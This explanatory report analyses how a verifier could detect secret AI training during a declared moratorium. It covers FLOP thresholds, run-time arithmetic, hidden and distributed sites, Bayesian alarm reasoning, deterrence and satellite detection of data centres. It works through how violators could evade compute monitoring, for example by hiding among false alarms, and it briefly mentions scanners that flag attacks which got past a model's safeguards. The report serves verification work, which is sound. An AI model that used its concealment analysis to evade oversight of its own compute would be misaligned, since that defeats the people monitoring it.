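# Detecting Secret AI Training During a Declared Moratorium

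## What a training moratorium forbids and what a violator must hide

A moratorium on AI training is a declared halt to building AI models above a stated size. One company or a group of companies can declare a moratorium, or states can write one into a treaty. People who call for a moratorium mostly want time, because they fear that developers will build systems more capable than humans before anyone knows how to control them. A company or state that keeps training while its rivals wait gains a lead in a valuable technology, so debate over a moratorium soon turns to whether anyone could detect cheating. That job falls to a verifier, which may be a rival state, an international body, a regulator or an outside researcher. What the verifier might detect depends on what the moratorium forbids and how much equipment and time the forbidden work takes.

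### Training and inference

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training is the computation that sets those numbers. The developer feeds the model text and other data, measures how badly it predicts what comes next, adjusts the parameters to reduce the error, and repeats this over trillions of words. Inference is the use of the finished model, with its parameters fixed, to answer questions or do work. Most moratorium proposals would still allow inference, since their purpose is to prevent the development of stronger models, not to shut down the ones people already use.

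Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips. Analysts usually compare sites in "H100-equivalents", a measure based on Nvidia's H100 chip. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, so 10,000 would cost roughly $300 million. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts around the clock. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, which cooling equipment must remove. The developer must also collect, filter or generate the data, and employ people with the necessary expertise. Scher and colleagues guess that only thousands or tens of thousands of people in the world could contribute to this kind of research. After a long series of smaller experiments, the final training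 run occupies the chips for weeks or months.

Training and inference use the same chips, power and cooling, so a verifier who sees only that a data centre is busy learns little about whether its owner is breaking a moratorium. The difference is in how the chips work together. In a large training run, thousands of chips work in step on one problem and constantly exchange updates to the model's parameters, whereas a small group of chips can answer a customer without communicating with other groups.

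### Where the proposals draw the line

A training run's size is usually measured by the number of arithmetic operations it takes, or FLOP (floating-point operations). The totals are written as powers of ten, so 10^25 is a one followed by 25 zeros, and adding one to the exponent means a run ten times larger. A typical moratorium sets one such number as its threshold.

Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that four name a threshold. The strictest is the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superintelligent AI as a likely cause of human extinction. The other three, all from 2025, are a plan for a global "pause button" by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future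 Human* by Anthony Aguirre.

| Proposal | Forbidden above | Licensed or monitored above | Limit on computing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for post-training) | 10^22 FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None given | None given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Ban above 10^19 FLOP per second, licence above 10^17 |
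| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Ban above 10^20 FLOP per second, licence above 10^18 |

The loosest ban allows a thousand times more training compute than the strictest. Scher and colleagues chose a low threshold because nobody knows what scale of training produces a dangerous model, and they call their figures best guesses that need more study. Their threshold is just below the estimates they cite for some well-known 2025 models, including about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. The MIRI draft would have made it illegal to train either model, though neither was large enough to need a licence under the two proposals that set the ban at 10^27 FLOP.

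A training limit could also use a measure other than FLOP. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026) discusses a suggestion by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on "pretraining loss", a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later stages of training. Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, published Anthropic's own loss figures in reply. Secret violations of such a limit would be harder to detect than violations of a FLOP threshold, because a site's chips and power supply limit how many FLOP it can perform, while nothing observable from outside the site reveals a model's loss.

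### Why post-training and research blur the line

Developers first pretrain a model on huge quantities of text, which produces a raw model. Post-training then turns it into something useful. Much of this stage is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make the successful ones more likely. The gains can be large. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, Kaplan's figures show almost the same pretraining loss for Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, while their scores on Anthropic's internal capability index rose from 130 to 133 to 140. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 on that index against 137 for GPT-4.5, although GPT-4.5 had the better pretraining result. Comparisons between the two companies are rough because each measures loss on its own data, but the three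 Claude models can be compared directly. Their scores show that developers could keep making models stronger if a moratorium halted only pretraining.

For this reason the MIRI draft sets a separate, lower limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, and it counts any further training of a model older than the treaty as post-training. Miotti and colleagues give no number for this stage and would instead require a licence for any modification that raises a model's capabilities. That rule is closer to what people worry about, but it gives the verifier no quantity to measure.

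Reinforcement learning also makes training harder to distinguish from inference. The model's attempts at each task, called rollouts, are inference, the same kind of computation as answering a customer. Only the adjustment that follows changes the parameters. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a plan for slowing AI by shifting companies' computing power away from research, accordingly lists rollouts under a company's internal inference, along with its coding agents and evaluations. Customer conversations can also be used for training. In the paper's hypothetical example of a company's public report, 2% of computing power goes to conversations with customers that later feed back into training.

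Developers can also make progress through research experiments that stay far below any threshold. They test new methods on small models, and the successful ones reduce the computation the next large model needs. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the FLOP needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three every year, and that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut it by a factor of 7.2. Their draft therefore restricts some research outright and allows runs above 10^22 FLOP to use only techniques on an approved list. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval, so small experiments are subject to the research restrictions but not to routine checks of the chips. Dean and Larsen admit that they cannot define capabilities research precisely. As a working rule, they count any computation that makes models more capable, even if it also makes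 them safer. In their hypothetical report, such research takes 64% of a company's computing power, and serving customers takes 19%. A violator who wanted to keep up with the frontier, rather than repeat a known method, would have to hide a large amount of research computation as well as a long training run.

### How long a forbidden run takes

The length of a run follows from simple arithmetic:

time = total FLOP / (number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation)

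Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's top speed that it achieves in practice. It is always well below one, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. The MIRI draft gives the H100's speed as 989 trillion operations per second in a common 16-bit number format. Take 10,000 of these chips at 40% utilisation, a middling assumption:

10,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 ≈ 3.96 × 10^18 FLOP per second

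A run of 10^25 FLOP then takes about 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. The same calculation can be reversed to find how many chips a violator would need to finish the run in a year.

| Size of run | Time on 10,000 H100s | H100s needed to finish in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 7 hours | 8 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 3 days | 80 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 29 days | 800 |
| 10^26 FLOP | About 290 days | 8,000 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 8 years | 80,000 |

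These figures depend on the assumptions. The 29 days fall to 23 at the 50% utilisation that Scher and colleagues use in their cost estimates. Calculating in a coarser 8-bit format roughly doubles the speed of H100-generation chips and halves the time. The MIRI draft addresses possible disputes over how to count such operations by using the higher of the actual number and the 16-bit equivalent.

Even so, the table shows how much a violator's needs depend on the threshold. A violator in a hurry needs one of the world's larger data centres to reach 10^27, while a patient one can reach 10^24 with 80 chips, which cost about $2.5 million at the price above and draw as much power as a modest commercial building. MIRI's limit on post-training is lower still, and a company with 10,000 chips could exceed it overnight. Using fewer chips leaves a smaller purchase and building to explain, but training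 takes longer, which adds months in which an employee may talk.

The formula also explains the speed limits in two of the proposals. Miotti and colleagues' ceiling of 10^19 FLOP per second corresponds to about 10,000 H100s at full speed. A machine of that size would need about eight years to reach the banned total of 10^27 FLOP, so the limit on the total hardly matters for a developer who obeys the speed limit. Aguirre's ceiling is ten times higher, and a machine at that limit would reach the banned total in under ten months. Speed limits are useful to verifiers because an inspector can count the chips in a data center but not the operations they have already performed.

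A violator may be able to train a frontier model with less than 10^26 FLOP. In December 2026 Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than that. Such a run would take at most 290 days on the example's 10,000 chips, and at most 29 days on 100,000. A ban at 10^27 FLOP would not have stopped any of those models, though the larger ones might have needed a licence. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, called the disclosure "really bad news" for treaties that depend on monitoring computing power. It also relayed a clarification that the figure includes post-training.

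The disclosure covers only "most" models, so Anthropic's largest may have used more, as Vladimir Nesov pointed out in reply to backslashN. Nesov supposed 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the stronger Claude Fable 5.0, and estimated that methods discovered since would bring an equally capable model down to about 10^26. These are guesses, but they agree that the compute needed for a given capability is falling. If the threefold yearly saving continued through a moratorium, a model that takes 290 days to train on 10,000 chips today would take about 98 days after one year and 33 after two. A threshold that is safe at signing will stay safe only if the research also stops or the parties keep lowering the threshold.

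### Three places to train in secret

The easiest place for forbidden training is a declared site, a data centre whose existence and owner the verifier already knows. The chips, power supply and staff are all there for a lawful reason, so the violator has to hide only what the chips are computing. In a centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents, a tenth of the capacity is enough for a 10^25 run in a month. Dean and Larsen argue that companies' own reports on how they use their chips would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, and that extra auditing could hold the error to about 6%. But if a company owned a million H100-equivalents and the audit missed 6% of them, those 60,000 could complete a 10^26 run in seven weeks. Koopmanschap and Barten are more hopeful about declared sites because inspectors with permanent access can cut the power if all else fails, though this assumes a treaty that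 lets the inspectors in.

A hidden site is one the verifier has not been told about. A violator who uses one gives up the cover of lawful work and must conceal the building, its electricity and cooling, the chip deliveries and the people who go there every day. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that large secret state-run AI facilities probably did not exist yet, but warned that this could change as governments came to see what was at stake. The chips for one may already be in circulation. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Most of these are surely in ordinary businesses that nobody has listed. Still, a year-long run of 10^26 FLOP needs only 8,000 H100s and about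 8 megawatts, which makes the site slightly too small to find reliably in satellite images.

The remaining possibility is to spread one run over many small sites linked by ordinary networks, which engineers call distributed training, so that no single site has to stand out. This makes the run slower, because links between cities are far slower than the cables inside a data centre and the chips sit idle longer waiting for data from one another. If utilisation falls by half, the run takes twice as long. To counter this threat, Scher and colleagues cap the memory as well as the speed of any unmonitored group of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten count training over slow links among the trends that will make thresholds harder to enforce. Scattering the chips does little to hide their purchase or the people who write the software and keep the system running, so trade records and human sources are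 more useful than photographs for detecting this kind of cheating.

### Who is hiding from whom

A company that hides training from its own government is in the weakest position, because the government can demand meter readings from the electricity utility, examine customs records and company accounts, make cloud providers identify their customers, send inspectors and protect employees who come forward. A government that wants to look can get access to almost every signal. It may not want to, for instance if the company's secret work also gives the nation a lead, and the case then becomes one of a state hiding from a rival.

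The rival has far fewer means of detection. Koopmanschap and Barten sort detection methods by the cooperation they require: satellites need none, aircraft need access to the airspace, which a state can refuse, and power records need the utility's help. Without cooperation, the rival must rely on what arms-control treaties call national technical means, a state's own ways of watching others without their consent, such as satellites and the interception of communications. It can also use spies and defectors, as well as sales records if the chipmakers are within its borders. Anything more depends on the treaty. The MIRI draft provides for challenge inspections, which are visits to a suspected site at another party's request, but the council that approves them begins with two members, the United States and China, and decides by consensus. Read literally, that would let either country block an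 inspection of its own territory.

When a company has only promised to pause training, and no law backs the promise, those checking whether it has broken its word have no legal powers. Journalists, researchers and competitors can buy satellite images, read job advertisements and study each new model on its release. They need the company's permission to look inside, as did anyone who wanted to check the pauses that companies declared in 2026. Companies sometimes give that permission. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes Anthropic's plan to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

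Such access may come with limits on what evidence the evaluator can publish. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, a close look at how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Readers of a compliance report written on those terms would have to trust the evaluator's conclusions without seeing much of the evidence behind them. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish how they use their chips in a document that carries legal penalties for false statements, starting with the safety frameworks under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and later in financial disclosures.

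## How suspicion is calculated from imperfect signals

Most of what a verifier can observe has an innocent explanation. A site that starts to draw ten more megawatts may house a secret cluster of chips or a refrigerated warehouse, and an engineer who stops publishing may have joined a hidden project or just changed jobs. How suspicious a verifier should be after seeing such a signal depends on how often violators produce it, how often innocent parties do, and how common violators were to begin with (the base rate). People easily forget the base rate and accuse innocent parties as a result.

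### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the theorem of probability that combines these quantities. In words: take the share of all sites that are guilty and set off the alarm, and divide it by the share of all sites that set off the alarm for any reason. In symbols, with V for a violation and A for an alarm:

P(V | A) = P(A | V) × P(V) / [P(A | V) × P(V) + P(A | not V) × P(not V)]

P(V | A) is the probability of a violation given an alarm, and P(V) is the base rate of violations. P(A | V) is the share of violators that the signal flags, and P(A | not V) is the share of innocent sites that it flags.

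Suppose that one of 1,000 large sites is training in secret, and that a signal flags 95% of violators and 5% of innocent sites. These rates are hypothetical; real ones have to come from field tests and laboratory experiments. On average, the signal flags 0.95 guilty sites and about 50 of the 999 innocent ones, so the chance that a flagged site is guilty is 0.95 / 50.9, or about 2%.

The alarm is still useful because it cuts the list of suspects from 1,000 to 51 and lowers the chance that an unflagged site is guilty to about 1 in 19,000.

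A second signal is easier to add if the rule is written in odds, the chance of guilt divided by the chance of innocence:

odds after the alarm = odds before × P(A | V) / P(A | not V)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, here 0.95 / 0.05 = 19. *Agentic Security* (2026), a paper on automated security testing, treats this ratio as the one number that determines how far to trust an alarm. Its example is software that scans an AI model's replies for signs that an attack has got past the model's safeguards. Such software typically catches about 90% of successful attacks but also flags 30% of harmless replies, a ratio of only 3. In one test, such software reported many successful attacks, but most were refusals that quoted the harmful request.

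In the example of the 1,000 sites, the odds start at 1 to 999. One alarm raises them to 19 to 999, and a second independent alarm of the same quality raises them to 361 to 999, a probability of about 27%. Only two or three innocent sites remain on the list. A third alarm would bring the probability to 87%. But a verifier who waits for all three alarms will miss more violators, since a guilty site has an 86% chance of setting off all three.

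| Base rate | After one alarm | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 27% | 87% |
| 1 in 100 | 16% | 78% | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 68% | 98% | 99.9% |

Nobody knows the base rate for secret AI training, so each verifier has to guess it. An analyst who thinks one site in ten is cheating will treat a single alarm as a sign of probable guilt, while a colleague who gives the alarm the same weight but thinks the rate is one in a hundred will treat it as a reason to look again. Three independent alarms would bring their estimates close together.

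### When signals share a cause

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the signals are independent, meaning that a false alarm from one does not make a false alarm from the other more likely. Many data-centre signals are not independent. Suppose the first signal is a rise in power use and the second is new construction visible from space. A new battery factory produces both. If half of the innocent sites that set off the power alarm also set off the construction alarm, 25 of them stay on the list instead of two or three. The second signal's ratio drops from 19 to 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9, and the probability of guilt rises from about 2% to only 3.5%.

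An analyst who multiplied by 19 anyway would report 27%, nearly eight times too high. In such a case, the analyst should find out what the building is for before counting the second alarm. Evidence that would not come from a factory, such as a purchase of AI chips or a report from an employee, raises suspicion far more than another photograph of the same building site.

Violators can also make signals fail together. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) compares a set of detection methods to slices of Swiss cheese, where each slice covers the holes in the others. If two signals each miss 5% of violators independently, only 0.25% escape both. But if one act of concealment defeats both signals, the share that escapes stays near 5%.

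A clever violator will also cheat where detection is least likely. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) divides verification into separate tasks, including checking what declared data centres compute and searching for undeclared ones. Its rule of thumb is that the whole system catches a violation about as often as its weakest task does, because a violator needs to defeat only one. If inspectors would catch 95% of cheating at declared sites but 30% at hidden ones, the system would catch about 30%, and better monitors at the declared sites would hardly change that figure.

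### Detection over time

A signal that usually misses a violation may still catch it eventually. If the chance of detection is p in each year, the chance of at least one detection in t years is

1 − (1 − p)^t

With a yearly chance of 30%, this gives 51% after two years and about 66% after three.

Inspectors use the same calculation when they sample many items instead of waiting many years. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026), which considers how to check satellites for nuclear warheads, computes a violator's risk of detection as one minus the chance that every inspection finds nothing. The safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) rest on the same result. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, applies it to the records of a monitored data centre. If 1% of the records are false, 300 random checks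 have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them; if 0.1% are false, the same chance requires 3,000 checks. The number of checks hardly depends on the size of the data centre, so the largest sites need only a small fraction of their records checked. This sampling cannot detect training at hidden sites, because inspectors do not have their records.

Repeated checks help less when some violators are harder to detect than others. Suppose half of all hidden sites have a 60% chance of detection each year and the other half are too well concealed to be detected. The average chance of detection in the first year is 30%, but after three years the verifier has found only 47% of the sites and will never find more than half. False alarms also accumulate. An innocent site with a 5% chance of a false alarm each year has a 14% chance of at least one in three years and a 40% chance in ten.

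The larger problem is that three years may be far too long. A 30% chance of detection per year is less than a 3% chance over the 29 days that a 10^25 FLOP run takes on 10,000 H100s. Even a 290-day run would finish undetected three times in four. The verifier has more time to pick up signals if the violator must first buy chips and construct a building, but a violator who already has the machines gives no such warning. Wasil and colleagues therefore ask that warnings be reliable and come before the violator has gained a meaningful advantage.

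Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, builds this deadline into a model of two rival countries that have both paused. The chance of detection in time is

1 − e^(−mw)

where m is the average number of findings per month and w is the response window in months. The window is the time a secret program would need to overtake the rival, less the time the rival needs to restart its own work. Gan's follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to overtake a leader who stands still, because it has less to copy as it gets closer.

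The time available to detect a secret program before it catches up shrinks during the pause, because both countries keep adding chips and a program that starts later runs faster. In Gan's example, a program launched one year into the pause catches up in 8.6 months, and one launched after two years catches up in 5.7 months. The same monitoring that has a 30% chance of catching the follower in time at the start of the pause has a 16% chance two years later. These figures come from an illustrative scenario, but the time would shrink in any pause that let computing power grow.

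### Deterring a violator who fears detection

A verifier with a 30% chance of catching a violation may still deter it if the violator greatly fears being caught. Cryptographers have formalized this idea. *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, by Aumann and Lindell, studies joint computations by parties that distrust each other. Earlier work assumed that the parties either followed the rules or would cheat regardless of the consequences. Aumann and Lindell describe a "covert adversary", who is willing to cheat but does not want to be caught. They think this describes many companies and governments.

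Some cryptographic protocols guarantee that honest parties detect a cheat with at least a chosen probability, called the deterrence factor. In one such protocol, a party prepares a scrambled program and could secretly substitute a different one, so it must send two copies, and the other party opens one at random to check it. A cheat who tampers with one copy has a one in two chance of being caught. With ten copies, nine of them opened, the chance rises to nine in ten. Cheating can still succeed, so the protocol relies on fear of exposure to deter it, but it is much more efficient than a protocol that makes cheating impossible.

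Cankaya, a researcher at MIRI, carries the argument over to AI treaties. Cheating does not pay when

chance of detection × cost of detection > gain from cheating

If a state would lose five times as much from exposure as it could gain from secret training, any chance of detection above 20% is enough to deter it. Cankaya concludes that the verifier need not make every secret computation impossible. Unlike an open attacker, who can keep trying, a covert one is exposed the first time it fails, so several imperfect detection methods may together make the risk too high.

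In Gan's model, about a 32% chance of timely detection is enough to remove the incentive to cheat. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 from mutual restraint, 3.2 from a successful secret advance and 1.0 from an open race, which follows if the rival finds out in time. Undetected cheating therefore yields 0.7 more than compliance, and timely detection lowers the cheat's payoff by 2.2, so the break-even chance of detection is 0.7 / 2.2.

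At that level of monitoring, however, a country that cheats anyway succeeds 68% of the time. Reducing that to 10% would take six times as much monitoring, more than either country would pay for in Gan's example. This kind of deterrence works against a rival that calculates as the model assumes, but much less well against one that misjudges the odds or values the prize more highly.

Being caught must also carry a real penalty. A government that expects secret training to give it a decisive lead may believe that nobody will be able to punish it afterwards. If so, the left side of the inequality is close to zero for that government, however good the monitoring is. Cankaya accepts that deterrence works only if punishment comes in time.

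### The false-alarm objection

So far the argument has assumed that only cheats are punished. Gan's model makes the same assumption, and Gan concedes that false findings could make agreement harder. If the verifier punishes every alarm, an innocent party also runs a risk, and compliance loses some of its advantage. Cheating then fails to pay only when

(chance of detection − chance of a false alarm) × cost of punishment > gain from cheating

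The risk of punishing innocent parties weakens deterrence, because complying no longer guarantees that a party will avoid punishment. The loss is small if violators have a 95% chance of being punished and innocent parties have a 5% chance. But if the chances over some period are 30% and 20%, two thirds of the deterrent is lost. If they are equal, the threat of punishment gives a party no reason to comply.

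Aumann and Lindell require every protocol to be "detection accurate", meaning that honest parties almost never accuse someone who has not cheated. Otherwise, they point out, someone who did cheat could blame a fault in the protocol. Cryptographers can often meet this condition because they design the whole exchange, but nobody can design the world's power grids and building sites so that only violators look suspicious.

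Cankaya's draft proposes, among other checks, that AI agents inspect samples of a data centre's work for forbidden uses. In the comments on the LessWrong version, one reader expected these agents to flag so many innocent cases that a cheat could persuade the verifier to ignore their flags. Another argued that a violator would not need to avoid the checks, because it could keep its violations about as frequent as ordinary errors and the verifier, used to false alarms, would dismiss them all. Cankaya had already noted in the draft that deterrence weakens if cheats can pass off anomalies as malfunctions, and that the agreement collapses if the verifier treats every malfunction as a violation.

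The best reply is that an alarm should start an inquiry and not a punishment. Cankaya wants the parties to agree beforehand on steps of increasing disclosure that end in a finding of either error or malice. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes such a ladder:

- The verifier asks for an explanation, perhaps through a permanent commission of experts from both sides.
- If doubt remains, it investigates the particular site or company, with more interviews, satellite images and random checks.
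- It may then demand more intrusive access, at the risk of exposing the owner's secrets.
- In an extreme case it can ask the owner to switch off some or all of the chips during the investigation, which may be very expensive.
- Other parties may impose part of a penalty, so that nobody can build up a large violation out of many ambiguous ones.

Nuclear inspectors already work from imperfect signals. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), satellite images are often ambiguous and documents from intelligence agencies may be fake, so treaties let the verifier request more information and sometimes inspect almost any place in a country.

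The ladder catches most violators and rarely accuses innocent sites. If the verifier accuses a site only after it fails three independent checks, each with the 95% detection rate and 5% false-alarm rate of the earlier example, it accuses 86% of violators and one in 8,000 innocent sites. The later checks also add little work, because the second covers 51 sites and the third only three or four.

The second commenter replied that the detector's false alarm rate limits what any later procedure can establish. That is right if the later steps re-examine the same evidence, but the argument is much weaker if they bring in another kind, such as a chip count or an interview with the operators. The verifier can usually get such evidence at a declared site. At a suspected hidden site, the state may refuse entry, and its refusal proves little, since a complying state also has secrets to protect.

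A violator can hide among ordinary errors for a while. Suppose a data centre's monitors produce 60 innocent mismatches a year, a number that varies by about eight through chance alone. A violator who adds one a month brings the total to 72, which chance could plausibly explain. After three years the excess is 36, while chance accounts for a variation of about 13, and luck is no longer a good explanation. Detection in this example therefore takes three years, and it works only if the verifier knows the normal rate and keeps count, which is why Cankaya's proposal to test the system for typical errors before using it is important.

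The main weakness of the reply is the time it takes, because every step of an inquiry uses up part of the response window. In Gan's example, monitoring gets more expensive as the window shrinks, and after about 19 months it costs more than cooperation is worth to the two countries. With a two-month delay between a finding and the response, this happens after about 11 months. The parties can save some of this time by agreeing on the steps, the deadlines and the inspectors' right of entry when they sign.

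The inquiry must also convince people outside it, since other states will have to support any sanctions. *Calling Out Cheaters*, which builds on Aumann and Lindell's work, describes a protocol that gives an honest party a certificate of the other's cheating. The honest party can publish the certificate, and nobody can forge one to frame the innocent. The protocol is expected to deter cheating even if the chance of detection is small, because cheaters would fear public disgrace. Cankaya's system might supply similar proof at declared sites, because the owner commits in advance to records that it cannot later change unnoticed, but photographs of a hidden site don't provide such proof.

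### Where to set the alarm

Most signals are quantities, such as megawatts that nobody can explain, and the verifier must decide how large a quantity counts as an alarm. A low level catches more violators and troubles more innocent sites. Here are three hypothetical settings for the same 1,000 sites, one of them guilty:

| Alarm level | Violators caught | Innocent sites flagged | Chance that a flagged site is guilty |
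|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 5 | 11% |
| Middle | 95% | 50 | 2% |
| Low | 99% | 200 | 0.5% |

No setting is correct in itself, because the choice depends on what each error costs. A response is worthwhile when the probability of guilt exceeds

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed violation)

The verifier needs several probability thresholds, low for requests for information and high for sanctions. If missing a violation is 100 times as bad as sending a needless request, the verifier should send one whenever the probability of a violation is above 1%. A site with a single alarm has a 2% probability, so it should get a request. If wrongly imposing sanctions does as much harm as missing a violation, the verifier should impose them only when the probability is above 50%, which takes three independent alarms in the example.

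The two errors also harm different people. A company that is falsely accused loses working time and perhaps trade secrets, and it could lose far more if it is wrongly ordered to switch off its chips. A missed violation harms the states and companies that kept their promise and, if the fears behind the moratorium are justified, everyone else. A rival state loses little when somebody else's data centres are inspected, so it will want a low alarm level, while the owner will want a high one, and both can defend their preference as prudent.

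When several parties decide together, their voting rule affects the threshold for acting. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) models a four-member alliance that votes on whether to retaliate against an attack. Requiring fewer votes makes retaliation more credible but raises the risk of escalation over a false alarm. When two votes were enough, the alliance responded to about 92% of real attacks, averaged over 13 sets of assumptions about its members' judgement. The MIRI draft requires consensus for a challenge inspection, which sets a much higher threshold because the suspect has a vote.

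## Finding data centres by power, cooling and satellite images

A hidden data centre needs electricity and cooling, whatever its owner says the building is for. Both require large equipment that mostly stands outdoors. Satellites can photograph this equipment without anyone's permission, so a rival state would naturally try satellite images first. The images work well for very large sites and badly for small ones, and the size at which they stop working determines which moratoriums they could help to enforce.

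### From electricity to heat

Practically all the electricity a chip uses ends up as heat, because the chip only switches tiny currents on and off. A pump, by comparison, turns part of its electricity into motion, and an aluminium smelter stores part of it in the metal. Chips drawing ten megawatts give off as much heat as 5,000 two-kilowatt room heaters in one building, and they would overheat within minutes without cooling.

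Air or liquid carries heat from the chips to a circuit of water. Chillers, which are industrial refrigerators, cool the water. The heat then leaves through fans that blow it into the air or through cooling towers that evaporate water. If evaporation removed all ten megawatts, the towers would lose about 350 tonnes of water a day. Fans and towers need open air, so builders put them on the roof or beside the building. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI says his group looks at cooling first because it helps them estimate a site's power, and from that its computing capacity and cost.

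The load is also unusually steady. Most offices and shops use far more electricity by day than by night, while a data centre draws nearly as much at four in the morning as at noon. This steady draw is below the site's full capacity. Epoch AI puts the average at 60–80% of capacity, because some machines are always idle or under repair.

Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 10 megawatts (MW) for 10,000 H100s would give 100 MW for 100,000. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) estimates that 100,000 would need about 70 MW for the chips alone and about 150 MW with the rest of the servers and the network. Newer chips do more computing per watt. Epoch AI's data centre catalogue entry *Fluidstack Lake Mariner* lists 20,000 H100-equivalents running on 16 MW, excluding cooling. If satellites can find only sites above 10 MW,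 each generation of chips allows more computing to fit below that limit.

### What is visible at each size

Koopmanschap and Barten asked what an observer could still recognise each time a site becomes ten times smaller. The last column of this table adds how much training a site of each size could do in a year, at the 40% utilisation assumed earlier.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment outside | Training possible in a year |
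|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100–150 MW | Long rows of towers or chillers around very large halls | 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, out of proportion to the building | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP |

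A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square metres, less than a third of a football pitch. A cooling tower would make it stand out, because buildings that small rarely have one. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. Cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW of heat. However, 3% of a million smaller buildings is still 30,000, so a tower on a small building justifies only a closer look.

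This clue is weaker at a tenth of that size. Reference designs for 1 MW data centres use air-cooled chillers, long boxes that are also found on supermarkets and mid-size offices. An installation of 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre shipping container, and its cooling units resemble the packaged air conditioners found on 43% of American commercial buildings. A closer look from an aircraft would not help, because the equipment has no distinctive features.

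Because of these limits, satellite images could help substantially in enforcing the loosest bans but almost not at all in enforcing the strictest. Only a site near the top of the table could break a ban at 10^27 FLOP within a year, and such a site is hard to overlook. Sites of the two smallest sizes could break the bans at 10^25 and 10^24 FLOP.

### How reliably a satellite image identifies a data centre

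The 10 MW limit is based on one experiment. In 2025 the researcher Joshua Clymer published a classifier, a program that uses satellite images to predict whether a building is a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed the four smaller sites (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). One of the 0.5 MW sites was a university's cluster.

The sample thus contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so recognition could start to fail anywhere in that range. The range includes the 8 MW site described earlier, which is large enough for a year-long run of 10^26 FLOP.

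Koopmanschap and Barten give neither the number of large sites in the sample nor the share of ordinary buildings that the classifier wrongly flagged. A perfect detection score means little without the number of sites tested. If Clymer tested ten large sites and the classifier found all ten, the true detection rate could be as low as 74% at the 95% confidence level. If it found a hundred out of a hundred, the rate would be at least 97%. The false positive rate matters even more in a search of a whole country. A classifier that wrongly flagged one ordinary building in a thousand would flag 1,000 of them in a million. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis, and suggest intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

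The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, by a trained image analyst, is less confident about detecting even large sites. It covers data centres of at least 50 to 100 MW and warns that they may be impossible to find from scratch because the buildings can look too generic. It also describes automated detection as mostly an idea so far. The sources disagree partly because they consider different tasks. It is much easier to tell a data centre from a warehouse when given pictures of both than to find a data centre in a province full of warehouses.

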